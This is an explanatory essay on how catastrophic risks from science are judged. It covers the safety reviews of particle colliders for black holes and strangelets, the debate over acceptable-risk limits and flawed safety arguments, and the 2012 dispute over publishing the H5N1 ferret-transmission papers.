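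The claims became stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The Safety Assessment Group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee wrote that the new work excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. None of the three documents gave an overall probability of disaster. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, had told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were instructed to say the probability was zero, not very small.

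The CERN Scientific Policy Committee said that the argument from white dwarfs would need further work before anyone applied it to colliders with much higher energy than the LHC. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) took up this work in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They excluded stable charged black holes and studied how stable black holes would affect white dwarfs and neutron stars.

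### Plaga's objections

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government, posted a critique in August 2008. He called the paper by Giddings and Mangano excellent, but argued that some risk of catastrophe remained.

Plaga based one objection on a different model of black holes, which Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002. In some versions of this model, microscopic black holes evaporate much more slowly. Plaga calculated that one such black hole near the collider might release energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second. He also argued that the survival of white dwarfs might not rule out the danger, because black holes could behave differently inside them.

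Plaga also questioned the assumption that a black hole must have at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong. Giddings and Mangano had considered this assumption cautious. Plaga replied that nobody could reliably predict how lighter black holes would behave, and that some might pass through a white dwarf without stopping.

Giddings and Mangano answered within 19 days. They said that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently, that an equation in their own paper ruled out the danger, and that the scenario seemed implausible. They gave the last two points only a sentence each and did not discuss the lighter black holes. Plaga denied the inconsistency, and the exchange ended there.

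In a 2009 paper with Sergio Fabi, Casadio and Harms then argued from their own earlier work that black holes at the LHC could not grow catastrophically. This counts heavily against Plaga's first objection, because the people who knew the model best rejected the conclusion he had drawn from it. By November 2009, CERN had still not answered his point about lighter black holes. That point identifies an assumption that the evidence from white dwarfs depends on, but it does not show that lighter black holes are dangerous.

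Plaga had also proposed raising the collider's energy in steps. CERN did so for a different reason, an electrical fault that damaged 53 magnets in September 2008, before any collisions had taken place. It restarted the machine at half the planned energy and didn't reach 13 TeV, close to the design energy of 14 TeV, until 2015.

### Why the courts did not decide

Opponents of the LHC sued in several places, but no court ruled on the physics. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because treaties give CERN immunity from legal proceedings in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email that gave no reasons. A plaintiff in Germany tried to make the government use its CERN membership to block operation at full power. That case had also failed by early 2009, although an appeal had gone to the constitutional court.

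Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the worry about RHIC, sued the US government in Hawaii with Luis Sancho. They could not easily bring CERN itself before a US court, so they argued that American funding and participation required an environmental impact statement under US law. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the American role was too small to give the court jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate mattered "to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in the political process. A victory for Wagner and Sancho would have required only a pause while officials wrote the statement.

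Eric Johnson, the law professor who wrote *The Black Hole Case*, thinks courts should hear such disputes. A judge could not check the equations, but could question the laboratory's scientists under oath and order it to produce documents. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* suggests that judges look at the conditions in which experts reached their conclusion, including their career interests, the culture of their field and the complexity of the argument, since a longer chain of assumptions leaves more room for bias.

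This would give outsiders a way to test the process. But a judge who found a conflict of interest would still have to decide whether the physics was wrong, and almost everyone qualified to advise on that would come from the same field. CERN's immunity would also still be an obstacle.

### A foregone conclusion?

Johnson thinks the physicists reasoned towards the result CERN needed. They gave a confident assurance, and when new theory undermined it, they produced another that was just as confident. The reviews followed public alarm and had to fit the collider's schedule. Johnson compares the 2008 review to a drug company asking five of its own employees to declare a product safe. Disinterested experts were scarce, since CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists use its facilities, and many of the rest know physicists who do. As a partial remedy, Francesco Calogero, a physicist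 who had written about the risks of RHIC, proposed that one team assess the danger objectively while another tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous, but CERN did not set up an opposing team.

Johnson's most striking evidence comes from John Ellis, a member of the Safety Assessment Group, who told Physics World in 2010 that there was "no scientific motivation for these reviews" and called them "a foregone conclusion". He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. Ellis seems to have meant that the cosmic-ray argument had already settled the matter. But Giddings and Mangano had shown that the simplest form of that argument did not cover stable neutral black holes, so a scientific question had remained open.

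Physicists see this history as an improvement in the argument. The 2003 study relied on black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation, whereas the 2008 work did not. The Scientific Policy Committee overstated the change when it described it as replacing "highly plausible theoretical concepts" with observations of cosmic rays and stars, because the calculations of how black holes would stop inside matter and grow still rely on theory. But much of that theory concerns how ordinary matter behaves, which physicists have tested far more thoroughly than the evaporation of black holes.

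The content of the 2008 paper supports the physicists' reading. Giddings had helped to raise the problem in 2001, and he and Mangano reported results that were awkward for CERN, including the Earth's inability to stop neutral black holes and the short growth times in five and six dimensions. They could have left these out if they had only wanted to reassure people. The review procedure supports Johnson, because CERN chose the reviewers and controlled when the public saw the evidence, and nobody was assigned to argue the other side. Johnson himself considers a disaster very unlikely and says his criticism does not show the LHC to be dangerous.

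The collider's operation since then cannot settle the disagreement, although Ellis told colleagues shortly before the planned start that within weeks they would know the group had been right. Running without incident is evidence against Rössler's five-year estimate and the explosion Plaga described. But in the cases that most troubled Giddings and Mangano, a black hole would take at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

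## How small must the risk be, and can a safety report show that it is?

There is no agreed limit. Kent calculated that existing safety rules would limit the risk from an experiment that might destroy the Earth to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, roughly two million times lower than the best-known bound for RHIC. No single calculation could show that a risk is that low, because the chance of a mistake in it is much larger.

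### From probabilities to expected deaths

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used the rate at which stars explode to put the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, over ten years. Kent notes that a typical American runs a comparable risk of dying in a shark attack in any given year. Because a dangerous strangelet would kill everyone rather than one person, Kent multiplied the probability by the number of people then alive, about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths: 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120.

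The same multiplication works for the other bounds on the strangelet risk.

| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, counting iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, counting gold-iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Brightness of galaxies, if strangelets burn stars up slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
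| Rate of supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, counting iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and Kent accepts that the true risk is exactly zero if physicists understand the subject correctly. Part of the difficulty is that "probability" means two things here, as Calogero explained in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001). It can describe physicists' uncertainty about a fixed fact, whether dangerous strangelets can exist. If they can, it can also describe how often a collider would make one, which is a matter of chance.

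Kent judges a bound on the risk by asking whether one would go ahead if the true probability equalled it. If not, the bound is not reassuring enough on its own, though it might still contribute to a wider case.

The multiplication assumes that people are risk averse, so they do not prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size, and that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as one death. Under these assumptions, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. Kent guesses that most people would have tolerated fewer than about ten certain deaths from RHIC, and thinks it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it were certain to kill 120 people.

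Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent cited this remark as a warning to anyone who automatically trusts the risk expertise of scientists whom institutions choose to defend their experiments. Multiplying in this way is ordinary risk analysis when the purpose is to compare a tiny chance of an enormous loss with more familiar dangers. De Rújula's objection would have been fair if someone had presented the 120 deaths as a prediction.

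By this measure, a risk is negligible only if expected deaths are well below one, which requires a probability well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the bound in the bottom row of the table comes close, and it depends on the panel's most favourable assumptions.

### A limit borrowed from radiation rules

To find a stricter standard, Kent turned to the rules of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board for burying solid radioactive waste. Under these rules, the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people had to stay below one in 100,000, and operators had to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. The most exposed group usually contains between a few people and a few hundred, and a typical accident covered by the rules would kill fewer than ten.

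Kent took five deaths as typical. A one-in-a-million chance of killing five people is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing that by six billion gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounds to 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova bound, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times too weak to meet this standard. Even the strongest bound from the Moon is 2,000 times too weak. Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb, three in a million, was three billion times looser than Kent's standard.

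The limit falls much further if future lives count. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time during the Earth's remaining billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are at stake today, and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year. The radiation board required equal protection for people living at any future time, but its rule protects people who will exist. Destroying the Earth would prevent future people from existing, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who that would harm. He suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, since anyone who answers yes already places a high value on later generations.

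These limits are much less exact than the arithmetic makes them look. Kent's own test of fewer than one expected death over RHIC's ten years would permit a risk of about 10⁻¹¹ a year, more than 10,000 times the figure from the radiation rules. Both calculations use the same population and catastrophe, and differ only in their benchmark for acceptable risk. Kent doesn't expect everyone to agree on one number, and mainly wanted to start a debate that physicists had not been having.

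### Objections to so strict a limit

An obvious objection is that Kent considers the possible harm but ignores the benefits. Kent thinks this is partly fair, because the possible benefits of basic research might justify accepting a risk of more than 10⁻¹⁵ a year. But the comparison with 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, because nobody would have let RHIC run if it were certain to kill 120 people, however good its physics was. Anyone who appeals to the benefits also has to argue that the risk is worth taking, whereas Brookhaven and CERN had argued that it was negligible.

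Others told Kent that such a limit would stop far more than colliders and make life unliveable. He replied that regulators already work with limits of one in a million, and that nobody had shown it was impossible to reduce particular catastrophe risks much further. At RHIC, physicists could have done more theoretical work and begun with cautious experiments to test that work. If consistent limits proved unworkable in actual cases, people could revise them then. A related objection is that people knowingly take risks for pleasure, so survival is not their only value. Kent agrees, but finds no other value shared widely enough to base a policy on.

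Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of human extinction from an asteroid impact. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, the risk of extinction is perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year.

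Kent rejected the test, though he knew thoughtful people who found it reasonable. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. People may also learn to deflect asteroids, which would lower the natural risk. The test would not have helped the laboratories much, since the supernova bound narrowly fails it and the weakest bound from the Moon fails it by a factor of a thousand.

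### When the safety argument is wrong

All these comparisons take the reported bounds at face value. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why this is a mistake. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Readers also need to allow for the possibility that the argument is unsound.

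Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. In the sum, the term for a sound argument is about one in a billion, and the term for a flawed one is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

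A claim that disaster is impossible sets P(X | A) to zero but leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, so CERN's practice of giving the probability as zero did not remove the problem.

Extra uncertainty could lower a middling probability as easily as raise it. But it could raise a reported figure of one in a billion far more than lower it, because there is almost no room below that figure and a great deal above. For the same reason, the correction matters only for very small risks. It might turn 10 per cent into only 10.001 per cent.

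The result in this example depends heavily on its least certain input, P(X | not A). A flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion. If someone thinks the chance of disaster is only one in a million even when the safety report's argument is flawed, the total comes to about two in a billion, and the report's figure was nearly right. The formula doesn't supply the value of P(X | not A), but it shows that this value matters more than the last few decimal places of the report's estimate.

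### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues gathered the evidence they could find on error rates. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. Cokol and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

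None of these rates comes from collider safety reports, whose writers had more time to check their work than a nurse on a ward. Many errors are also harmless. The RHIC panel's published ratio for black holes seems to have been off by eleven powers of ten, but its conclusion still held. Kent's paper on acceptable risk had a mistake that doubled the panel's weakest bound. Kent corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson, the law professor who wrote about the LHC, queried the figure, but it didn't affect the paper's argument. Even so, these cases make it hard to believe that the chance of an important error is anywhere near one in a billion.

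Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to look for errors more systematically. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model specifies the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and which other planets to include. The calculation gives the asteroid's path. The theory and model need only be accurate enough for the question. The probability that the whole argument is sound is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the argument would have about a three in a thousand chance of failing.

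There are well-known examples of each kind of failure:

- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones.
- **Model:** In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
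- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity also heats the planet.

Castle Bravo is the most worrying of these for anyone reviewing a dangerous experiment, because highly trained physicists made the error even though they knew the stakes were high. Ord and colleagues also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, far above the risk it was supposed to bound.

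### The formula applied to the LHC

Ord and colleagues then asked what someone would have to believe to accept the LHC. They assumed a population of 6.5 billion and an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The probability of catastrophe must therefore be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They generously supposed that CERN's safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. On those numbers, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15 per cent.

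They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be treated as final. Many physicists would surely have put the chance far below 0.15 per cent, because nearly every imaginable disaster turns out to be impossible. But they would need to defend that judgement, and the safety report contained no such defence. The required figure also depends on the limit set for expected deaths. If the limit were ten instead of 1,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.0015 per cent.

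A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's layered case on black holes for combining arguments in this way. The layers are not strictly independent, but the connection between them strengthens the case. If the physics behind evaporation is wrong, black holes probably also keep their charge, which strengthens the argument that the Earth would have stopped charged ones.

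For strangelets the connections are less helpful. Calogero doubted that anyone could multiply the small probability that strangelets are negatively charged by the small probability that a collision can make them, because one unexpected feature of how hundreds of quarks behave together might change both. He also thought it plainly fallacious to multiply probabilities from theory by bounds from observations of nature. Kent explains that this is because the same mistake in theory could undermine both.

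Under this formula, Kent's limit is extremely hard to meet. If a safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, then meeting a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ requires the chance of disaster to be below 10⁻¹¹ even if the argument is wrong. Three fully independent arguments of the same quality would have only a one in 10¹² chance of all being wrong, and if they were, the chance of disaster could be as high as one in a thousand without exceeding the limit. Reviewers therefore gain much more from finding another independent argument than from lowering the risk estimate in the one they have.

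### Would this forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't rule out dropping a pencil, even though any action has some unknown chance of unforeseen disaster. They say that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil could destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, so the two tiny risks cancel out. Small probabilities can also sometimes be calculated. Lottery operators routinely calculate chances below one in a million, because they understand exactly how the draw works.

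This answer deals with pencils but not with the harder cases between pencils and colliders. Physicists had described specific ways a collider might do harm, so the risks of running it and of not running it don't obviously cancel. But an inventive critic can describe a mechanism for almost anything, and Ord and colleagues do not say how plausible a mechanism must be to deserve a full review, which someone has to judge before the formula is useful.

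They also applied the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. In the original example, the combined estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

### Survivor bias

The cosmic-ray argument may have another flaw, because people can exist only where the disaster has not happened. Even if empty space collapsed often, every observer would see a past without a collapse. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in *Nature* in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom claimed more generally that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers. The evidence from supernovae and white dwarfs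 largely avoids this problem, because people on Earth could survive the destruction of a distant star and see that it was gone.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for the bias by using the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if planet-destroying catastrophes were very frequent, nearly all civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed much earlier. The Earth's late formation therefore suggested that such natural catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years. They then used the RHIC panel's analysis to argue that the risk from accelerators was at least a thousand times smaller. This gave a bound of 10⁻¹² a year, which they called reassuringly small.

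Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the derivation contained "a fundamental error". One planet might form 5 billion years after the Big Bang and another 9 billion, with each needing 4.5 billion years to produce observers. If a hazard such as a killer strangelet strikes existing planets at a constant rate, both have the same chance of lasting that long. Frequent disasters would leave fewer inhabited planets, but those planets would not tend to have formed any earlier. The date of the Earth's formation is then no evidence of the rate.

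The derivation would work only for a catastrophe that also stops planets from forming later, such as a collapse of empty space. In that case, the younger planet's region would have had to escape collapse for 13.5 billion years, compared with 9.5 billion for the older planet's region. Kent's objection therefore removes the bound for strangelets and black holes, but does not refute it for vacuum collapse.

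Kent also objected that, on its most cautious assumptions, the RHIC panel had shown only that the accelerator risk was ten times smaller than the natural one, which would weaken the bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He thought it highly contentious to call even 10⁻¹² reassuring. That figure allows 0.006 expected deaths a year, so it would pass his test of fewer than one death over a decade, but it is a thousand times the limit he drew from radiation rules. Tegmark and Bostrom do not seem to have published a reply. Ord and colleagues repeated the 10⁻¹² bound in 2008 without mentioning Kent's criticism, though they warned that it depended on a complicated model of planet formation.

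The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that there is any bias to correct. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas imagines a Martian who would survive any disaster on Earth. After watching the Earth for ages without seeing one, the Martian would sensibly conclude that such disasters are rare. People on Earth have the same record, so they should conclude the same. Although they could not have seen a different record, their long survival is still evidence that the danger is low. Applied to Tegmark and Bostrom's model of vacuum collapse, this reasoning raises the lower bound on the average time between events from their 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion, at the same level of confidence.

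Thomas seems right that survival counts as evidence, although the argument depends on contested views about what people may infer from their own existence, and he expects disagreement on that point. Treating survival as ordinary evidence still leaves other gaps in the collider arguments, such as the possibility that strangelets decay before they reach a star.

### Decades without a disaster

RHIC ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The public radio station WSHU (2026) reports that it produced more than 300 trillion collisions. That is about 1,500 times the number of gold collisions the 1999 panel assumed, although many of the 300 trillion involved protons or light nuclei. The LHC began colliding protons in 2009, and CERN switched it off in June 2026 for an upgrade.

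RHIC's 25 years of safe operation add little evidence that the risk is small enough. If the risk of catastrophe had been 11 per cent a year, the chance of 25 safe years would have been only about 5 per cent, so a risk that large is implausible. But if the risk had been one in a thousand a year, the chance would have been more than 97 per cent. A safe record is almost as likely at that risk as at no risk, yet that risk is a trillion times Kent's limit. The dispute over survivor bias matters little here, because the evidence is weak even without any discount for that bias.

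Brookhaven's collider also ran for 25 years, although its safety case covered only ten. At the planned rate of collisions, the longer run would have raised the supernova bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which allows 300 expected deaths among six billion people. The actual rate was well above the planned one. CERN expects its upgraded collider, due to start in 2030, to collide particles at up to ten times the rate of the original design.

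RHIC's measurements were more informative than the fact that it ran without disaster. Physicists had predicted that the collisions would make an evenly expanding gas of quarks and gluons, but they found something closer to a liquid that flows almost without friction. The standard picture of these collisions was therefore wrong in an important respect, which supports Ord and colleagues' warning about models. But the error did no harm, which supports the physicists' belief that a mistaken model seldom means a disaster.

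### What reviewers could do differently

Kent wanted people to agree on limits on acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and for researchers to start checking well in advance whether their experiment could meet those limits. Neither happened at RHIC. Kent also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. Choosing a limit doesn't require knowledge of particle physics, so risk specialists and representatives of the public could do it. The physicists would then have to show that their machine met the limit.

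Ord and colleagues put most faith in replication for checking the technical work. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently and, if possible, reach the same conclusion from different theories. Where a theory also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, reviewers can compare those predictions with what has happened, though there are no small collider catastrophes to count. They believe such methods could often cut the chance of error by several powers of ten, but they give no measurements to support this. Repeating a calculation also will not expose a false theory that everyone shares.

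They also adopted Calogero's proposal for two opposing teams. A blue team would assess the danger, a red team would argue that it was real, and each would criticise the other's work over several rounds. Calogero considered all earlier reviews to be blue-team work, done in good faith but sometimes with too much concern for public relations.

Kent had already tried the red team's job alone in 2000, and the results suggest what a full team might contribute. Both groups of physicists had treated positively charged strangelets as harmless. Kent noticed that the repulsion that keeps them away from other nuclei might fail inside the Sun, where gravity forces matter together. This could happen only if someone sent contaminated material there, but laboratories reuse detector parts and space agencies launch probes towards the Sun. Kent thought the danger small and asked only for careful handling of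 the material. A panel whose task was to collect the arguments for safety had no particular reason to look for such a danger.

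## What did scientists and the WHO decide about the H5N1 experiments in 2012?

In February 2012 a WHO meeting recommended that two papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses eventually be published in full, and that researchers meanwhile extend a voluntary pause on the experiments behind them. The papers came out in May and June. The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, before anyone had agreed how much risk such work could carry.

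### A review that began at publication

H5N1 mainly infects birds and rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died. It did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, paid two groups to investigate, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By the autumn of 2011 both had made H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

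This was gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Fouchier argued that it would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild and test vaccines and drugs before a pandemic began. But an altered virus might escape, or someone might use the published methods to make one.

Nobody accused Fouchier of breaking a laboratory rule. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, makes this point in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The dispute started only when Fouchier wanted to publish. He had sat on the advisory board for the biosecurity code of conduct that the Netherlands adopted in 2007.

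The NIH funded both projects, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, it did not know that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had recommended a system for spotting such research, but four years later the government still had no comprehensive one.

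The late start of the review limited what any reviewer could do, because the viruses already existed and other scientists knew they could be made. Even if the NIH had refused funding earlier, this might still have happened. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the Rotterdam virologists had been considering such research since 1997, and Fouchier also had other funding.

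### Conclusions without the methods

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The biosecurity board began reviewing both in October 2011. On 20 December the NIH announced that the board had recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US government had accepted this advice, but neither it nor the board had the legal power to make the journals comply.

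The board regarded the papers as dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. Its members wrote in *Science* that their recommendation was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences, and that full publication would do more harm than good. Their article is reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). In 2005 the same board had supported full publication of two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic, according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017).

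The members called the situation "another Asilomar-type moment". They wanted a rapid international discussion and did not want to leave the decision to "small segments of government, the scientific community, or society".

Their advice also depended on getting the missing details to the flu laboratories and health officials who needed them. The US government said it was working on a secure way to do this, but it had nothing ready.

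### The virus-sharing agreement and the pause

On 30 December the WHO said it was "deeply concerned about the potential negative consequences" of the research, but it also said that studies of H5N1 must continue under appropriate conditions. Much of its statement was about the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, an agreement that its member states had adopted in May 2011 after years of difficult negotiation.

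Under the framework, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate share samples, and the countries and organisations that receive them share the resulting benefits. Laboratories must also work with scientists in the country a virus came from and give them credit. Fouchier had used a strain from Indonesia, and Kawaoka had used one from Vietnam. If Western laboratories studied Asian samples and then withheld the results, the countries that supplied the samples might stop sending them.

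On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. During it, they would do no research that produced H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The NIH and other US agencies agreed to observe the pause too.

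The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 asked for time to assess its hazards, but the flu researchers had a different emphasis when they paused theirs. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) says the pause was meant to explain the benefits of the work, describe the precautions already in place, and let governments and other organisations review their policies. Only the policy review left much room for a decision against the research.

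### Twenty-two people in Geneva

Before the WHO's meeting on 16 and 17 February, Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre in the United States, called for international oversight like the WHO's supervision of smallpox research (KERA News' *Questions about bird flu research swirl around private WHO meeting*). The WHO instead asked participants to set aside the broader debate and find "practical, feasible, ad hoc solutions" to the questions of who should see the results and what should happen to the viruses.

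Avian Flu Diary's *WHO releases list of participants* (2012) names all 22 participants, including Kawaoka, Fouchier and his department head, and an editor from each journal. Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that had funded the work, and Paul Keim, the biosecurity board's acting chair, also attended. Six participants ran WHO collaborating centres for influenza. Three participants came from Indonesia and one from Vietnam. Only one, Jerome Singh of South Africa, specialized in ethics.

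The participants read the full and censored versions of both papers under tight security. They found that censorship would be difficult, because someone would have to decide who should get the missing details, send them securely to laboratories in many countries, and make sure the recipients kept them secret. Some participants also doubted that censorship would hide much, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

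Everyone agreed that nobody could set up such a system quickly. Most therefore favoured publishing both papers in full, once the WHO and others had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety and security. Keiji Fukuda, a WHO assistant director-general, told reporters after the meeting that Keim and Fauci had dissented (CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012)). The WHO's list of consensus points includes "a preference, from a public health perspective, for full disclosure" and does not mention the two dissenters.

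The group saw no purpose in destroying the viruses and advised leaving them in Rotterdam and Madison. It wanted the pause to continue until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work, but it wanted other research on H5N1 to go on. It set no deadline, though Fukuda hoped for "a matter of months".

### Experts with a stake

On the day the meeting ended, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman sent a journalist a critique. In *The H5N1 Debate Needs Respectful Dialogue, Not “Education” or One-Sided Advocacy*, Sandman (2012) argued that the WHO could not be neutral because it had a fragile virus-sharing agreement to protect. It had also invited mostly flu scientists and health officials, whom people expected to oppose restrictions. Sandman saw nothing wrong with such a meeting if everyone understood that it was "one side's caucus".

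Flu scientists can estimate how a virus might spread, but Sandman's main objection was that these experts were also answering "how safe is safe enough", which he called "a values question for society". He added that they had "a horse in the race". Kent had made much the same complaint about the physicists who reviewed the colliders.

Sandman also noticed that scientists' views on two unrelated questions tended to match their views on restrictions. One question was whether ferrets are a good guide to flu in people. The other was whether doctors had missed many mild human cases, which would make H5N1 less deadly than the official figures suggested. Scientists who wanted restrictions tended to think that ferrets were a good guide and to doubt that many cases had been missed, while their opponents tended to believe the reverse. This was Sandman's impression rather than the result of a survey,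 but it suggests that people on both sides were choosing their facts to suit their conclusions.

In the WHO's defence, its interest in virus sharing was also a public interest, since laboratories need samples to track how the virus is changing. The meeting also did not give the researchers everything they wanted, because it prolonged the pause and delayed the papers. Outsiders could not judge the danger without seeing the papers, as the European Union's disease agency (ECDC) said of its own assessment later that month in *Laboratory-created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012).

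The meeting could have included a wider range of people and still kept the papers confidential. The US biosecurity board included experts in law and security, and its members had read the same papers in confidence.

Sandman feared that the WHO would now try to "educate" people out of their concerns. The WHO's later account of its follow-up work, reproduced in Cambodian News Update (2012), partly confirms his fear. The main aims were to raise awareness of the research "and its public health value", help governments respond to public anxiety, and support the continuation of responsible research. They did not include asking the public whether the work should continue.

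### The US board votes again

On 29 and 30 March the US biosecurity board considered revised versions of both papers, along with unpublished data on the disease and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, provided he made some scientific clarifications.

The two sides differed over what Fouchier's paper revealed and how soon anyone could benefit from it.

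| Question | The majority | The six who voted against Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon use it to cause harm? | Probably not. It did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes. The altered viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would it help to detect a natural pandemic? | It might improve monitoring and the choice of vaccines | Not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and monitoring was too weak to catch one in time |
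| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the results could damage it | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to be fully realised in the near term |

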